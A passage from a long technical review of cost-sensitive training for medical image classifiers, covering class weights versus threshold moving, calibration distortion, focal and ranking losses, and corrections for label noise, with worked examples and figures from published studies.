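Combining weighted training with a lower threshold can count the error cost twice. A network trained with a weight of 20 and then given a threshold of 1/21 flags every patient whose disease probability exceeds 1/401, or about 0.25%.

Many developers balance the classes, either by weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency or by resampling until half the training images are diseased. This differs from weighting by cost because, like balanced accuracy, it ties the cost ratio to prevalence rather than to the harm of a miss. Most published experiments test balancing, so they show how weights affect training but not what happens when the ratio is chosen to reflect harm to patients.

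### Weights can fade as training continues

Cost weights matter when a model must trade one error against another. A large network can fit all its training images, so it faces no such trade-off on them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the effect of the weights in this case. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, making 1,000 passes through 10,000 photographs, with 17 weightings from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other.

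Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. The 17 models trained with different loss weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while models that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. Changing the loss weights by a factor of thousands therefore changed the predictions no more than changing the random seed did.

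Tripathi and Hemachandra's example of three points on a line shows why. Two healthy points are at 3 and 8 and a diseased one is at 12, but here the labels are correct and the cost ratio is 20. The classifier gives a point at x the score w(x − c), where c is the cut and w is the steepness. When w is 2, the weighted cross-entropy is lowest with the cut at about 9.2, which leaves more room on the diseased side than the halfway cut at 10 would. But since every point is already on the correct side, training can always reduce the loss further by increasing w. The best cut is 9.7 when w is 5 and 9.97 when w is 50, and it approaches 10 whatever the cost ratio.

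*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect formally, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives an intuitive explanation. Giving a point a weight of 20 is like including it 20 times, and the extra copies don't move the boundary that lies as far as possible from both classes.

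Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the score grows, so a factor of 20 shifts the score by only about 3, which is negligible once scores reach the hundreds. They propose a loss that shrinks more slowly, like one divided by the score. With that loss, the best cut in the example stays at about 8.7 however steep the classifier becomes. In their experiments on photographs, it beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. But the weights are still hard to interpret. In a simplified linear setting, their guarantee requires weights near the cube of the class imbalance, or about 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1.

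Medical networks rarely train under the conditions in which loss weights lose all their effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, a rescaling step in many standard image networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. A language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes through the data needed more than 100 before the most extreme loss weights stopped affecting it.

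The developer therefore can't tell what cost ratio the finished network applies. A weight of 20 might act like 15 or like 2, depending on the penalty and the stopping time, neither of which is related to patient harm. In the same experiments, removing images had a more lasting effect than weighting. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the predictions shifted towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

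A threshold of 1/21 is also less reliable when a network has memorised its training images, because such a network tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. A diseased test image that it gets wrong may score 0.001, well below the threshold. Elkan discusses the same problem in naive Bayes, an older type of classifier whose probabilities are too extreme but usually in the right order. He advises finding the threshold empirically instead of changing the class proportions, and this advice also applies to deep networks as long as they rank images well.

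### What weighting does to the predicted probabilities

When weighting does work, the output is no longer a probability of disease. In the table above, a patient with a 5% risk gets an output of 51%. This does no harm if the software only shows "flag" or "clear", but a doctor who reads 51% as the patient's risk may recommend surgery that a 5% risk wouldn't justify.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the distortion in 3,369 women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, 20% of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regression models to age and two ultrasound measurements, either on the original data or after balancing the classes in one of three ways. They deleted benign cases, copied malignant ones, or used SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones.

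The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 throughout. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Balancing the classes raised sensitivity to around 70% and lowered specificity to the mid-70s. Moving the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, had the same effect.

The balanced models greatly overestimated risk. The calibration intercept, which is zero when predicted risks are right on average and negative when they are too high, fell from about zero to between −1.32 and −1.50. This is close to the drop expected in theory. Balancing multiplies the odds of disease by the number of healthy cases per diseased case, here 4.2, which should lower the intercept by the natural logarithm of 4.2, or 1.44. For a woman with a true risk of 10%, the prediction rises to 32%. Using the balanced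 models to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have had a negative net benefit, meaning it would have been worse than referring nobody.

That study tested only resampling, but a weighted loss has the same ideal output and should shift the odds in the same way. Larger datasets show the same pattern for resampling. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, none of them using images. Balancing the classes lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 0.029 to 0.080. In a task where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, copying the diabetic cases moved one model's calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.27, a shift of 3.07, close to the 3.18 that the formula predicts.

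A distortion this predictable is mostly reversible. If the network learned the weighted probabilities correctly, the disease probability is

η = q / (q + r(1 − q)),

which turns an output of 51% back into 5%. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, refitting the intercept corrected the average risk in all but one scenario, where deleting cases had left about 50 for a model with 24 predictors. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, developed a method for recovering probabilities from a class-weighted network and validated it on the detection of pneumonia in chest X-rays.

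For a deep network, the formula is only a starting point, because the effective weight may be smaller than r. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the miscalibration. Fully correcting the probabilities gives the same result as training with an ordinary loss, unless the weights also improved the ranking of patients.

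### Comparing weighting with threshold moving

If weighting and threshold moving differ only in where they place the cut-off, a developer can get the same trade-offs between sensitivity and specificity from either. In an early comparison, *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof (2003) found that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

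Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, ran a broader test on 45 yes-or-no tasks. Thirty were synthetic, and ten of the other 15 involved recognising handwritten digits. He chose each threshold on validation data held out from training, then measured the F1 score. The table shows the average gain in F1 over the same type of model with no correction and a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Tuned threshold alone | SMOTE and a tuned threshold |
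|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Small neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

Adding class weights to a tuned threshold made the results slightly worse. For the three models to which Musayev could apply class weights, the combination gained 0.055 on average, compared with 0.067 for tuning the threshold alone. The average gain from tuning alone falls to 0.059 when the fourth model, a neural network, is included.

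The neural network is the exception, and it is the model most like a medical image classifier. SMOTE helped it far more than tuning the threshold did, which suggests that resampling changed what the network learned and not only its cut-off. But the network was small and worked mostly on synthetic tabular data. SMOTE creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, and interpolating between two X-rays doesn't produce a realistic third. F1 also doesn't measure expected cost, so a different method might do best at a cost ratio of 20.

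Published experiments on medical images compare weighted training with unweighted training more often than with a moved threshold. In *Deep Learning for Wound Tissue Segmentation* (2025), class weights barely changed the best Matthews correlation, a score based on true and false positives and negatives. It was 66.4% with weights and 66.0% without on one version of the data, and 46.1% with weights and 46.4% without on another. *Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?* (2021) notes that class weights raise accuracy on the rare class but lower it on the common one, as a lower threshold would.

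Weighting the loss doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold. In *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (2025), an image network trained with weighted cross-entropy on three classes had its highest macro-averaged F1 score with thresholds of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.91, rather than the default of one third for each class.

*A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) argues for weighting because the best threshold depends on the class imbalance, so it varies between studies and researchers don't know it in advance, whereas 0.5 is often suitable after weighting. This is a fair argument if the aim is balanced accuracy. If the aim is to minimise harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + r), which doesn't depend on the imbalance. Researchers can set this threshold before they see any data, but it requires accurate probabilities.

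### Focal and ranking losses

Focal loss, which is common in medical imaging, gives more weight to images that the network finds difficult. For an image whose correct label has predicted probability p, the loss is

−α(1 − p)^γ × log p.

*Thyroid Nodule Detection and Classification on Small Datasets*, a study of ultrasound images, sets α to 1 and γ to 2. The factor (1 − p)² is then 0.01 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.90 when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.05. Easy healthy images, which dominate the training set, therefore contribute very little to the loss.

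Focal loss gives more weight to difficult images, which are not necessarily those where an error would do the most harm. With α at 1, it assigns the same loss to a missed cancer and an equally confident false alarm, and the ideal output is still 0.5 when the true probability is 0.5. It pulls other probabilities towards 0.5. With γ at 2, an image with a true disease probability of 4.8% gets an ideal output of about 25%, so a developer who kept the threshold at 1/21 would flag every patient with a risk above roughly 0.03%. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion*, a study of skin lesions, adds a weight for each class to correct class imbalance, though such weights could also encode a cost ratio.

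Ranking losses compare scores with one another. Pedreira, Fernandes and Zanchetta, in *FRCS-Net*, combine one with severity weights in their Focal-Ranking Cost-Sensitive (FRCS) loss for chest X-rays:

FRCS loss = weighted asymmetric loss + λ × average of softplus((z_j − z_i)/τ).

The asymmetric loss applies the focal factor only to absent findings, which removes the effect of easy negatives but keeps the full effect of each positive. Its weights run from 1 for a normal image to 3 for hernia and reflect how dangerous and how rare each condition is. In the ranking term, z_i is the score of a present finding and z_j the score of an absent one. Softplus, a smooth version of max(0, x), makes the penalty grow when the absent finding has the higher score. The constant λ sets the term's strength, and τ sets its sharpness.

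Pedreira and colleagues tested the loss on 23,635 images from the NIH ChestX-ray14 dataset, of which only 134 showed a hernia. They trained a DenseNet-121 network in two stages, first with the asymmetric loss alone and then with the full FRCS loss, and compared it over five runs with a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

| | Ordinary cross-entropy | Asymmetric loss | FRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
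| F1 for hernia | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| AUC for hernia | 0.923 | – | 0.944 |
| Sensitivity for hernia at 95% specificity | 0.70 | – | 0.83 |
| Average AUC, all classes | 0.880 | – | 0.883 |

The abstract presents the rise in F1 from 0.00 to 0.63 as the main result. The ordinarily trained network, which had the F1 of 0.00, had clearly learned to recognise hernias, since its AUC was 0.923. Its scores for rare conditions were mostly below 0.2, so it flagged no hernia correctly at the cut-off used for F1, presumably 0.5. With the threshold moved to give 95% specificity, it found 70% of hernias. Pedreira and colleagues don't report an F1 score for ordinary training with a tuned threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in that comparison.

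Sensitivity at 95% specificity is a fairer comparison, because each network gets its own threshold. FRCS still gained 14 percentage points, which suggests a real improvement in ranking. But the test set held only about 27 hernias, so the gain amounts to about four patients. The ranking term may have contributed little, since it raised F1 by only 0.02 over the asymmetric loss, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.14.

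### When training with costs helps

When a model is too simple to use every informative sign, training with costs can change which sign it learns, which moving the threshold cannot do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are diseased and the model can use only one of two signs. Sign A appears in 120 diseased patients and 8 healthy ones, and sign B in 196 diseased patients and 320 healthy ones. Ordinary cross-entropy favours A, with an average loss of 0.30 compared with 0.37 for B. If a missed case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold for the model that uses A flags everyone, at an expected cost of 0.80 per patient. Cross-entropy weighted by these costs favours B. Flagging the patients with sign B misses 4 cases and causes 320 false alarms, which halves the expected cost to 0.40.

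A large network can learn both signs, so it has less to gain from weights. It may still fail to learn the signs of a very rare disease in the training time available. A random batch of 64 images from the chest X-ray set has about a 69% chance of containing no hernia. Multiplying the loss on hernia images by 20 doesn't change that, and it makes the few batches with a hernia change the network much more than the others do. Resampling, which shows the network diseased images more often, gives steadier training. This is a reason to prefer it to weighting for the rarest conditions, if the developer corrects the probabilities afterwards.

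Setting the threshold on validation data works as well as cost-sensitive training when the ordinary network ranks patients well and the validation set contains enough disease. Musayev's gains from tuning the threshold were largest, at 0.120, when there were 15 to 40 negative cases for each positive one, and fell to 0.045 beyond 100 to 1. He suggests that the validation sets at those higher ratios held too few positive cases to locate the best threshold. Pedreira and colleagues' validation set would have had about 13 hernias, so one patient would change the measured sensitivity by nearly eight percentage points. With so few cases, it is probably safer to recalibrate the probabilities on all the validation images and use a threshold of 1/(1 + r) than to search for the threshold with the lowest cost.

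A network with accurate probabilities can also serve hospitals with different cost ratios or disease prevalence without retraining. Elkan's correction for prevalence multiplies a patient's predicted odds of disease by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. If a network trained in a clinic where 20% of patients are diseased predicts a risk of 30%, the same image in a screening programme with 0.5% prevalence indicates a risk of 0.9%. At a cost ratio of 20, the clinic should flag that patient but the screening programme should not. The correction assumes that images of diseased patients look the same in both places, and that images of healthy patients do too.

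## What do noisy labels do to cost weights?

A cost weight applies to every image labelled diseased, whether or not the patient has the disease. If some healthy images are mislabelled as diseased, they also receive the extra weight, which trains the network to flag healthy images.

In *Risk-Aware Robust Learning*, Pereira and Cordeiro (2026) grouped DermaMNIST's seven kinds of skin lesion into malignant (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis) and benign (the other four). This made 1,366 of the 7,007 training images (19.5%) malignant. They then flipped up to 40% of the labels at random and trained each method with and without a twentyfold weight on images labelled malignant. The table, calculated from these figures, shows which images receive the extra weight at 40% noise.

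| True state | Label | Images | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | malignant | 820 | 25% |
| Benign | malignant | 2,256 | 69% |
| Malignant | benign | 546 | 1% |
| Benign | benign | 3,385 | 5% |

About 73% of the images labelled malignant are benign. The weight of 20 applies to these wrong labels as well as the correct ones, so false "malignant" labels have more than two thirds of the influence on training.

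### Above 4.8% noise, flagging everyone looks best

At a cost ratio of 20, the cost threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Under symmetric noise at rate ρ, even an image that is certain to be healthy has probability ρ of being labeled "diseased". Once ρ exceeds 1/21, every image has a noisy disease probability above the threshold, so flagging every image minimizes expected cost on the noisy labels.

For other cost ratios r, the limit is 1/(1 + r), which is 25% at a ratio of 3 and about 1% at a ratio of 100. The limit applies only to ρ−, the share of healthy images labelled diseased. The 3–5% error rate quoted earlier for radiologists' daily work would be close to the limit at a ratio of 20 if it were the same for both classes.

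The network can still rank patients correctly. With a weight of 20 and 20% symmetric noise, the ideal output is 83% for a certainly healthy image and 99% for a certainly diseased one. A threshold between these values would separate the two images, but the usual 50% threshold flags both. Some of the networks that Pereira and Cordeiro trained with the weight flagged most benign images.

### Correcting the weight

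Natarajan and colleagues prove that a developer can correct for class-conditional noise by replacing the cost threshold δ with

α* = ρ− + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)δ.

α* is the probability that an image whose true disease probability is δ gets a noisy label of diseased. The matching weight on images labelled diseased is (1 − α*)/α*.

To see why this works, suppose 210 images look alike and 10 of them are diseased. The disease probability is then 1/21, the borderline at which flagging and clearing have the same expected cost. The right weight for "diseased" labels makes their total weight equal to that of the "healthy" labels, so it is the number of "healthy" labels divided by the number of "diseased" ones.

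| Noise | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy | Right weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Symmetric, 5% | 19.5 | 190.5 | 9.8 |
| Symmetric, 20% | 48 | 162 | 3.4 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 86 | 124 | 1.4 |
| ρ+ 30%, ρ− 0% | 7 | 203 | 29 |
| ρ+ 30%, ρ− 2% | 11 | 199 | 18 |

A miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm in every row. Under symmetric noise, the cost weight on "diseased" labels must fall because false labels have inflated their number. When labellers only overlook disease, the weight must rise because the remaining "diseased" labels also have to make up for the missing ones. A 2% false-positive rate in the labels is enough to cancel that rise.

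CheXpert's pneumonia labels can miss disease when developers count uncertain studies as healthy. The right cost weight is about 27 if one in ten of those studies really shows pneumonia, and about 56 if half do.

The same correction works for a decision threshold. A developer can train with an ordinary loss on the noisy labels and flag images whose output exceeds α*, which is 22.9% at 20% symmetric noise. If the developer later gets a better estimate of the noise, they can change the threshold without retraining.

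### Comparing classifiers on noisy labels

The theorem also shows that, with the corrected weight, the cost of any classifier on noisy labels, not just the best one, is a fixed multiple of its true cost plus a constant that is the same for all classifiers. A developer can therefore use this noisy-label cost to choose between finished models.

The next table shows how classifiers C, D and E from the earlier clinic example score when the test labels have 20% symmetric noise. In that example, 200 of 1,000 patients are diseased. The calculation assumes that, within each class, the label errors are unrelated to the classifiers' errors.

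| | True expected cost | Noisy labels, weight 20 | Noisy labels, weight 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 1.63 | 4.08 | 0.784 |
| Classifier D | 0.86 | 2.71 | 0.688 |
| Classifier E | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.642 |
| Flag everyone | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.680 |

With the original weight, flagging everyone appears to have about a third of the cost of E, even though E is actually the best option. The corrected weight restores the true order, but it also shrinks every difference to an eighth of its true size, so chance could easily put the options in the wrong order on a small test set.

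### The unbiased loss

Natarajan and colleagues' second method keeps the original cost weight and changes the loss instead. Let ℓ_D be the penalty a prediction would receive if the patient were diseased, including the cost weight, and ℓ_H the penalty if the patient were healthy. The corrected penalties are

- [(1 − ρ−)ℓ_D − ρ+ℓ_H] / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) for an image labelled diseased
- [(1 − ρ+)ℓ_H − ρ−ℓ_D] / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) for an image labelled healthy.

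At 40% symmetric noise these are 3ℓ_D − 2ℓ_H and 3ℓ_H − 2ℓ_D. A diseased image gets the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Its average penalty is therefore ℓ_D, the penalty for the true label, which is why statisticians call such a loss unbiased.

Individual penalties can be far from that average. Suppose the network gives a healthy image a disease probability of 0.05 and the cost weight is 20. The true penalty is 0.05, but at 40% symmetric noise the corrected penalty is about +180 if the label is wrong and −120 if it is right. The gap between the two corrected penalties is (ℓ_D − ℓ_H)/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−), which grows without limit as ρ+ + ρ− approaches 1, and the variance grows with the square of the gap. The error bound in the paper contains a similar factor, (1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|)/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−), which is 1.7 at 20% symmetric noise, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. By that bound,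 keeping the same guarantee when noise rises from 20% to 40% takes about nine times as many images.

Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected logistic loss stays convex if the penalties for the two labels curve equally, so a linear model's training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A cost weight of 20 breaks that condition. By the same calculation as before, the corrected penalty for a "healthy" label stops being convex once symmetric noise exceeds 1/21, the same 4.8% threshold.

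Natarajan and colleagues compared the unbiased loss with the weighted loss on seven small benchmark datasets, none of them images. With logistic regression, the unbiased loss averaged about 2 points lower in balanced accuracy than the weighted loss at 20% symmetric noise. At 40% noise, it averaged about 12 points lower and was worse on all seven datasets. On the thyroid dataset at 40% noise, the unbiased loss had higher accuracy (83.1% against 76.4%), but its balanced accuracy was only 53.2%, barely better than guessing, against 72.4% for the weighted loss. The researchers tuned the noise rates on noisy validation labels, so variance may not explain the whole gap.

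### How wrong can the noise rates be?

Both methods require ρ+ and ρ−. At a high cost ratio, small errors in these rates have large effects. The table assumes a true noise rate of 20% in both classes and an intended cost ratio of 20.

| Noise rate the developer assumes | Weight used | Effective threshold on true disease probability | Effective cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | flags everyone | – |
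| 18% | 3.8 | 1.7% | 56 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 22% | 3.1 | 7.8% | 12 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 19.8% | 4 |

An error of two percentage points in the noise rate more than doubles the effective cost ratio or nearly halves it. Almost all of this sensitivity comes from ρ−. If the developer estimates ρ− correctly but assumes 30% instead of 20% for ρ+, the effective ratio is 24, which is close enough for most purposes.

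Natarajan and colleagues' own tests look much more reassuring, but they measured only accuracy and used only equal true noise rates. With assumed noise rates that were wrong by 10 to 40 percentage points, accuracy on six datasets mostly stayed close to its level with the true rates. For accuracy, δ is one half, and if the two assumed rates are also equal, α* is one half whatever their value. An error that keeps the assumed rates equal can't move the threshold, so the result doesn't carry over to a cost ratio of 20.

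### Estimating the noise rates

The usual estimate of ρ− is the lowest noisy-label probability that a network predicts, so it depends on a single prediction. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that probabilities at single points are very hard to learn accurately when images have many features. In a standard worst case with only ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

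Their alternative is to train a classifier to pick out a group of images that almost all carry the label "healthy", and to estimate ρ− as the share of that group labelled diseased. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving it takes four times as many images. A bias remains if some of the selected images are really diseased, and the bound on that bias grows as ρ+ + ρ− approaches 1.

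For two classes, the guarantee requires about 18,400 selected images to keep the sampling part of the error below two percentage points with 95% confidence. This figure covers the worst case. If all the selected images really are healthy and ρ− is 20%, about 1,600 would normally be enough. The rate ρ− matters most at high cost ratios, and it is also the easier of the two rates to estimate because healthy images are usually plentiful. Experts could estimate both rates directly by rereading a random sample of images, without relying on a network to find the healthy ones.

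Tripathi and Hemachandra propose a resampling method that doesn't use the noise rate. It keeps a share δ/(γ(1 − δ)) of the images labelled healthy, where γ is a constant the developer tunes. With γ at 1 and a cost ratio of 20, it keeps one in 20 and has the same 4.8% limit. At 20% noise, the right value of γ is about 0.17. But the developer has to find that value by tuning against some score, and the expected cost on noisy labels, with its weight of 20, favours flagging everyone.

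Noise-rate estimation has performed poorly on medical images so far. Ma and colleagues benchmarked two such methods, T-Revision and VolMinNet. On DermaMNIST with 20% instance-dependent noise, T-Revision reached 72.5% accuracy and VolMinNet reached 71.2%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training. On the three datasets with real label errors, only one of their six results beat ordinary training, VolMinNet's 47.5% on DRTiD against 46.4%.

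### Known noise rates do not prevent memorisation

Noise correction can fail even when the noise rates are known exactly. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on everyday photographs and gave it the exact rates of label noise. They used forward correction, which converts the network's predicted probabilities into probabilities for the noisy labels and compares those with the labels in the data. Accuracy rose early, then fell to the level of training with no correction.

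With two classes and ρ+ + ρ− below 1, an image's recorded label is always the best single guess for that image, so a network that has memorised its training set reproduces the wrong labels even when the noise rates are known exactly. The unbiased loss is even more vulnerable, because a network can make its training loss arbitrarily negative by pushing the disease probability towards zero on images labelled healthy. Feng and colleagues left this loss out of their main analysis because its negative penalties have no lower bound.

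Cost weights also have less effect when a network memorises its labels, as Byrd and Lipton found. A corrected weight of 3.4 therefore needs the same protection against memorisation as an uncorrected one, such as early stopping or a simpler model. Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network and blended pairs of training images. On CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise, this gave 82.5% accuracy, against 42.9% for plain forward correction. With 40% asymmetric noise, it gave 80.2%, against 87.2% for forward correction, so this protection can reduce accuracy when the simpler model can't learn enough.

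### Why one weight cannot fit every image

Under instance-dependent noise, each kind of image needs its own weight.

In the earlier example, labellers missed 4% of obvious lesions and 56% of subtle ones, or 30% overall. If they never mislabel healthy images, the right weight at a cost ratio of 20 is 21 for images where a lesion would be obvious and 47 for images where it would be subtle. Using the average noise rate gives a weight of 29 for both, which trains the network as if missing an obvious lesion were 28 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a subtle one, which doctors are more likely to overlook, were only 12 times as bad.

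False "diseased" labels separate the results for clear and blurred images more sharply. Suppose half the images are clear, with 1% symmetric label noise, and half are blurred, with 10%. A classifier trained with a weight based on the average noise rate, 5.5%, flags every patient with a blurred image. Among patients with clear images, it flags only those whose disease probability exceeds 8.9%, nearly twice the proper threshold.

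Setting a weight for each image would require knowing its noise rates, and the labels alone don't reveal them. If 40% of similar images are labelled "diseased", all of the patients may be healthy and the labellers wrong 40% of the time, or 40% of the patients may be diseased and every label right. Feng and colleagues describe identifying instance-dependent noise as generally ill-posed without strong assumptions. De Juan and colleagues point to earlier work in which the class-conditional assumption worked even when noise may have varied between images. That assumption has less room for error when the cost ratio is 20.

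### Filtering first and weighting afterwards

Many noise-robust methods filter the data before training, which changes the noise and therefore the right weight. Suppose that at 40% symmetric noise, a filter removes 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones, equally in both classes. The remaining noise rate is 12.9%, still well above the 4.8% limit, and the right weight is about 5. A weight of 20 would be correct only if the filter were perfect.

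Filters for mislabeled images rarely keep the same share of each class. If a filter keeps 90% of healthy images but only 60% of diseased ones, the weight on diseased images has to rise by half to compensate, even when all the remaining labels are correct.

No weight can compensate for a kind of image that the filter has removed altogether. In the earlier worked example, the loss cut-off discarded all 22 subtle lesions that labellers had caught, so a twentyfold weight applied afterwards multiplies only the 48 obvious lesions still labelled diseased. Without the filter, the same weight would make the 22 "diseased" labels on subtle lesions outweigh the 28 "healthy" ones by 440 to 28, while the 882 "healthy" labels on healthy images would still outweigh the 18 false "diseased" ones by 882 to 360. A network able to tell subtle lesions from healthy images would then flag the lesions and clear the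 healthy images.

Applying the weight before the filter can make the filter discard correct labels. If the filter ranks images by weighted loss, a weight of 20 raises the loss of an obvious lesion with a predicted probability of 0.80 from 0.22 to 4.5, and a cut-off at 1 discards it. Ranking by unweighted loss avoids this only if the network has not already trained with the weight. At 20% symmetric noise, a network trained with the weight ideally gives healthy images a predicted disease probability of 0.83. A correct "healthy" label then has a loss of 1.79 and a false "diseased" label a loss of 0.18, so the filter discards the correct labels and keeps the false ones.

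The safest order is therefore to filter with a network trained on an unweighted loss, compare images only with others that have the same label, estimate the remaining noise, and set the weight last. Pereira and Cordeiro followed part of this order, using ordinary cross-entropy for the first ten passes in the methods that need a warm-up, but they kept the weight at 20 at every noise level. They suspect that a filter with one cut-off for both classes removes too many malignant images and counteracts the weight, and they call for filters that account for the class and the costs.

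The same conflict arises in other fields. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy study, warns that standard Co-teaching may discard informative examples of real transient events instead of concentrating on the class with the noisy labels. In *Imbalanced Medical Image Segmentation with Pixel-dependent Noisy Labels*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the filter's threshold as the network learns, and apply a separate balancing loss to the rejected pixels instead of discarding them. They aim to protect rare classes, which helps with missed disease but doesn't set a cost ratio.

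A third approach estimates the noise together with the classifier instead of filtering the data. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) does this for problems where some errors matter more than others, and doesn't need the noise rates in advance. It resolves the ambiguity in the labels by assuming a specific mathematical form for how the classes differ, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on whether real images fit that form.

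## What happened when robust methods were tested on missed cancers?

Pereira and Cordeiro, the source of the twentyfold weight in the previous section, counted missed cancers directly. With noisy training labels, four noise-robust methods missed more cancers than ordinary training in 8 of 16 comparisons and fewer in the other 8. Adding a cost weight lowered the expected cost in only 9 of 20 cases, and most of the weighted classifiers did worse than a rule that flags every patient.

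### The set-up

The study appeared as a preprint in April 2026 and in the proceedings of a Brazilian health computing conference that June. Both versions have the same results table. In DermaMNIST, the skin lesion set, 392 of the 2,005 test images are malignant. Pereira and Cordeiro also reduced PathMNIST, the colorectal tissue set, to two classes. They counted tumour tissue and the supporting tissue around tumours as malignant, which put 1,654 of the 7,180 test patches in that class.

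They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels at random and left the validation and test labels correct. In every run, they trained a ResNet-18 network, pretrained on everyday photographs, for 200 passes through images of 64 by 64 pixels. They compared ordinary training with Co-teaching, DivideMix, UNICON and a "GMM filter", which adds DivideMix's loss-based split to ordinary training but doesn't relabel anything. They ran each method with and without the twentyfold weight. The paper doesn't give the benign weight, which was presumably 1.

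### Misses without a cost weight

The table shows missed cancers, then false alarms, for the unweighted methods. The counts for ordinary training come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its sensitivities and specificities.

| | DermaMNIST, 20% noise | DermaMNIST, 40% noise | PathMNIST, 20% noise | PathMNIST, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 123 / 372 | 59 / 910 | 305 / 237 | 307 / 432 |
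| GMM filter | 95 / 466 | 94 / 660 | 248 / 431 | 370 / 227 |
| Co-teaching | 150 / 231 | 193 / 334 | 237 / 254 | 374 / 188 |
| DivideMix | 116 / 415 | 8 / 853 | 276 / 370 | 450 / 238 |
| UNICON | 116 / 415 | 8 / 831 | 443 / 265 | 450 / 238 |

On PathMNIST at 40% noise, all four robust methods missed more cancers than ordinary training. Co-teaching had the best balanced accuracy of the five (0.870, against 0.868 for ordinary training) and higher plain accuracy than ordinary training (92.2% against 89.7%), but it missed 67 more cancers. It also raised 244 fewer false alarms, or 3.6 for each extra miss, so it did less harm overall than ordinary training if a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, but more if a miss is 20 times as harmful. DivideMix also had higher plain accuracy than ordinary training but missed 143 more cancers.

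On DermaMNIST with 20% label noise, co-teaching also had higher balanced accuracy than ordinary training (0.737 against 0.728) but missed 27 more cancers.

In other settings, the robust methods did better than ordinary training. On PathMNIST at 20% noise, Co-teaching missed 68 fewer cancers and raised only 17 more false alarms, which is an improvement at almost any plausible cost ratio. On DermaMNIST at 40% noise, DivideMix and UNICON both had fewer misses and fewer false alarms. With correct labels, all four robust methods missed slightly fewer cancers than ordinary training on both datasets.

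DivideMix missed almost no cancers on one dataset at 40% label noise and more than a quarter of the cancers on the other, so a developer couldn't have predicted from the method whether it would miss few or many.

Co-teaching ranked patients better than the other unweighted methods in all four noisy settings. On PathMNIST at 40% noise, its AUC was 0.963, against 0.922 for ordinary training. Its extra misses there therefore come from the threshold's position, not a poorer ability to recognise cancer. A possible explanation is that, as described earlier, small-loss selection discards "diseased" labels first and the network then underestimates risk, but Pereira and Cordeiro don't report which images were discarded.

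### When the cost falls because the network gets worse

On DermaMNIST, a network with ordinary training missed 123 cancers at 20% label noise and 59 at 40%. It missed fewer at 40% because it flagged 62% of all patients, including 910 of the 1,613 healthy ones. It had become worse at telling the two groups apart, and its AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.688. Its expected cost still fell from 1.41 to 1.04, because a miss counts twenty times as much as a false alarm.

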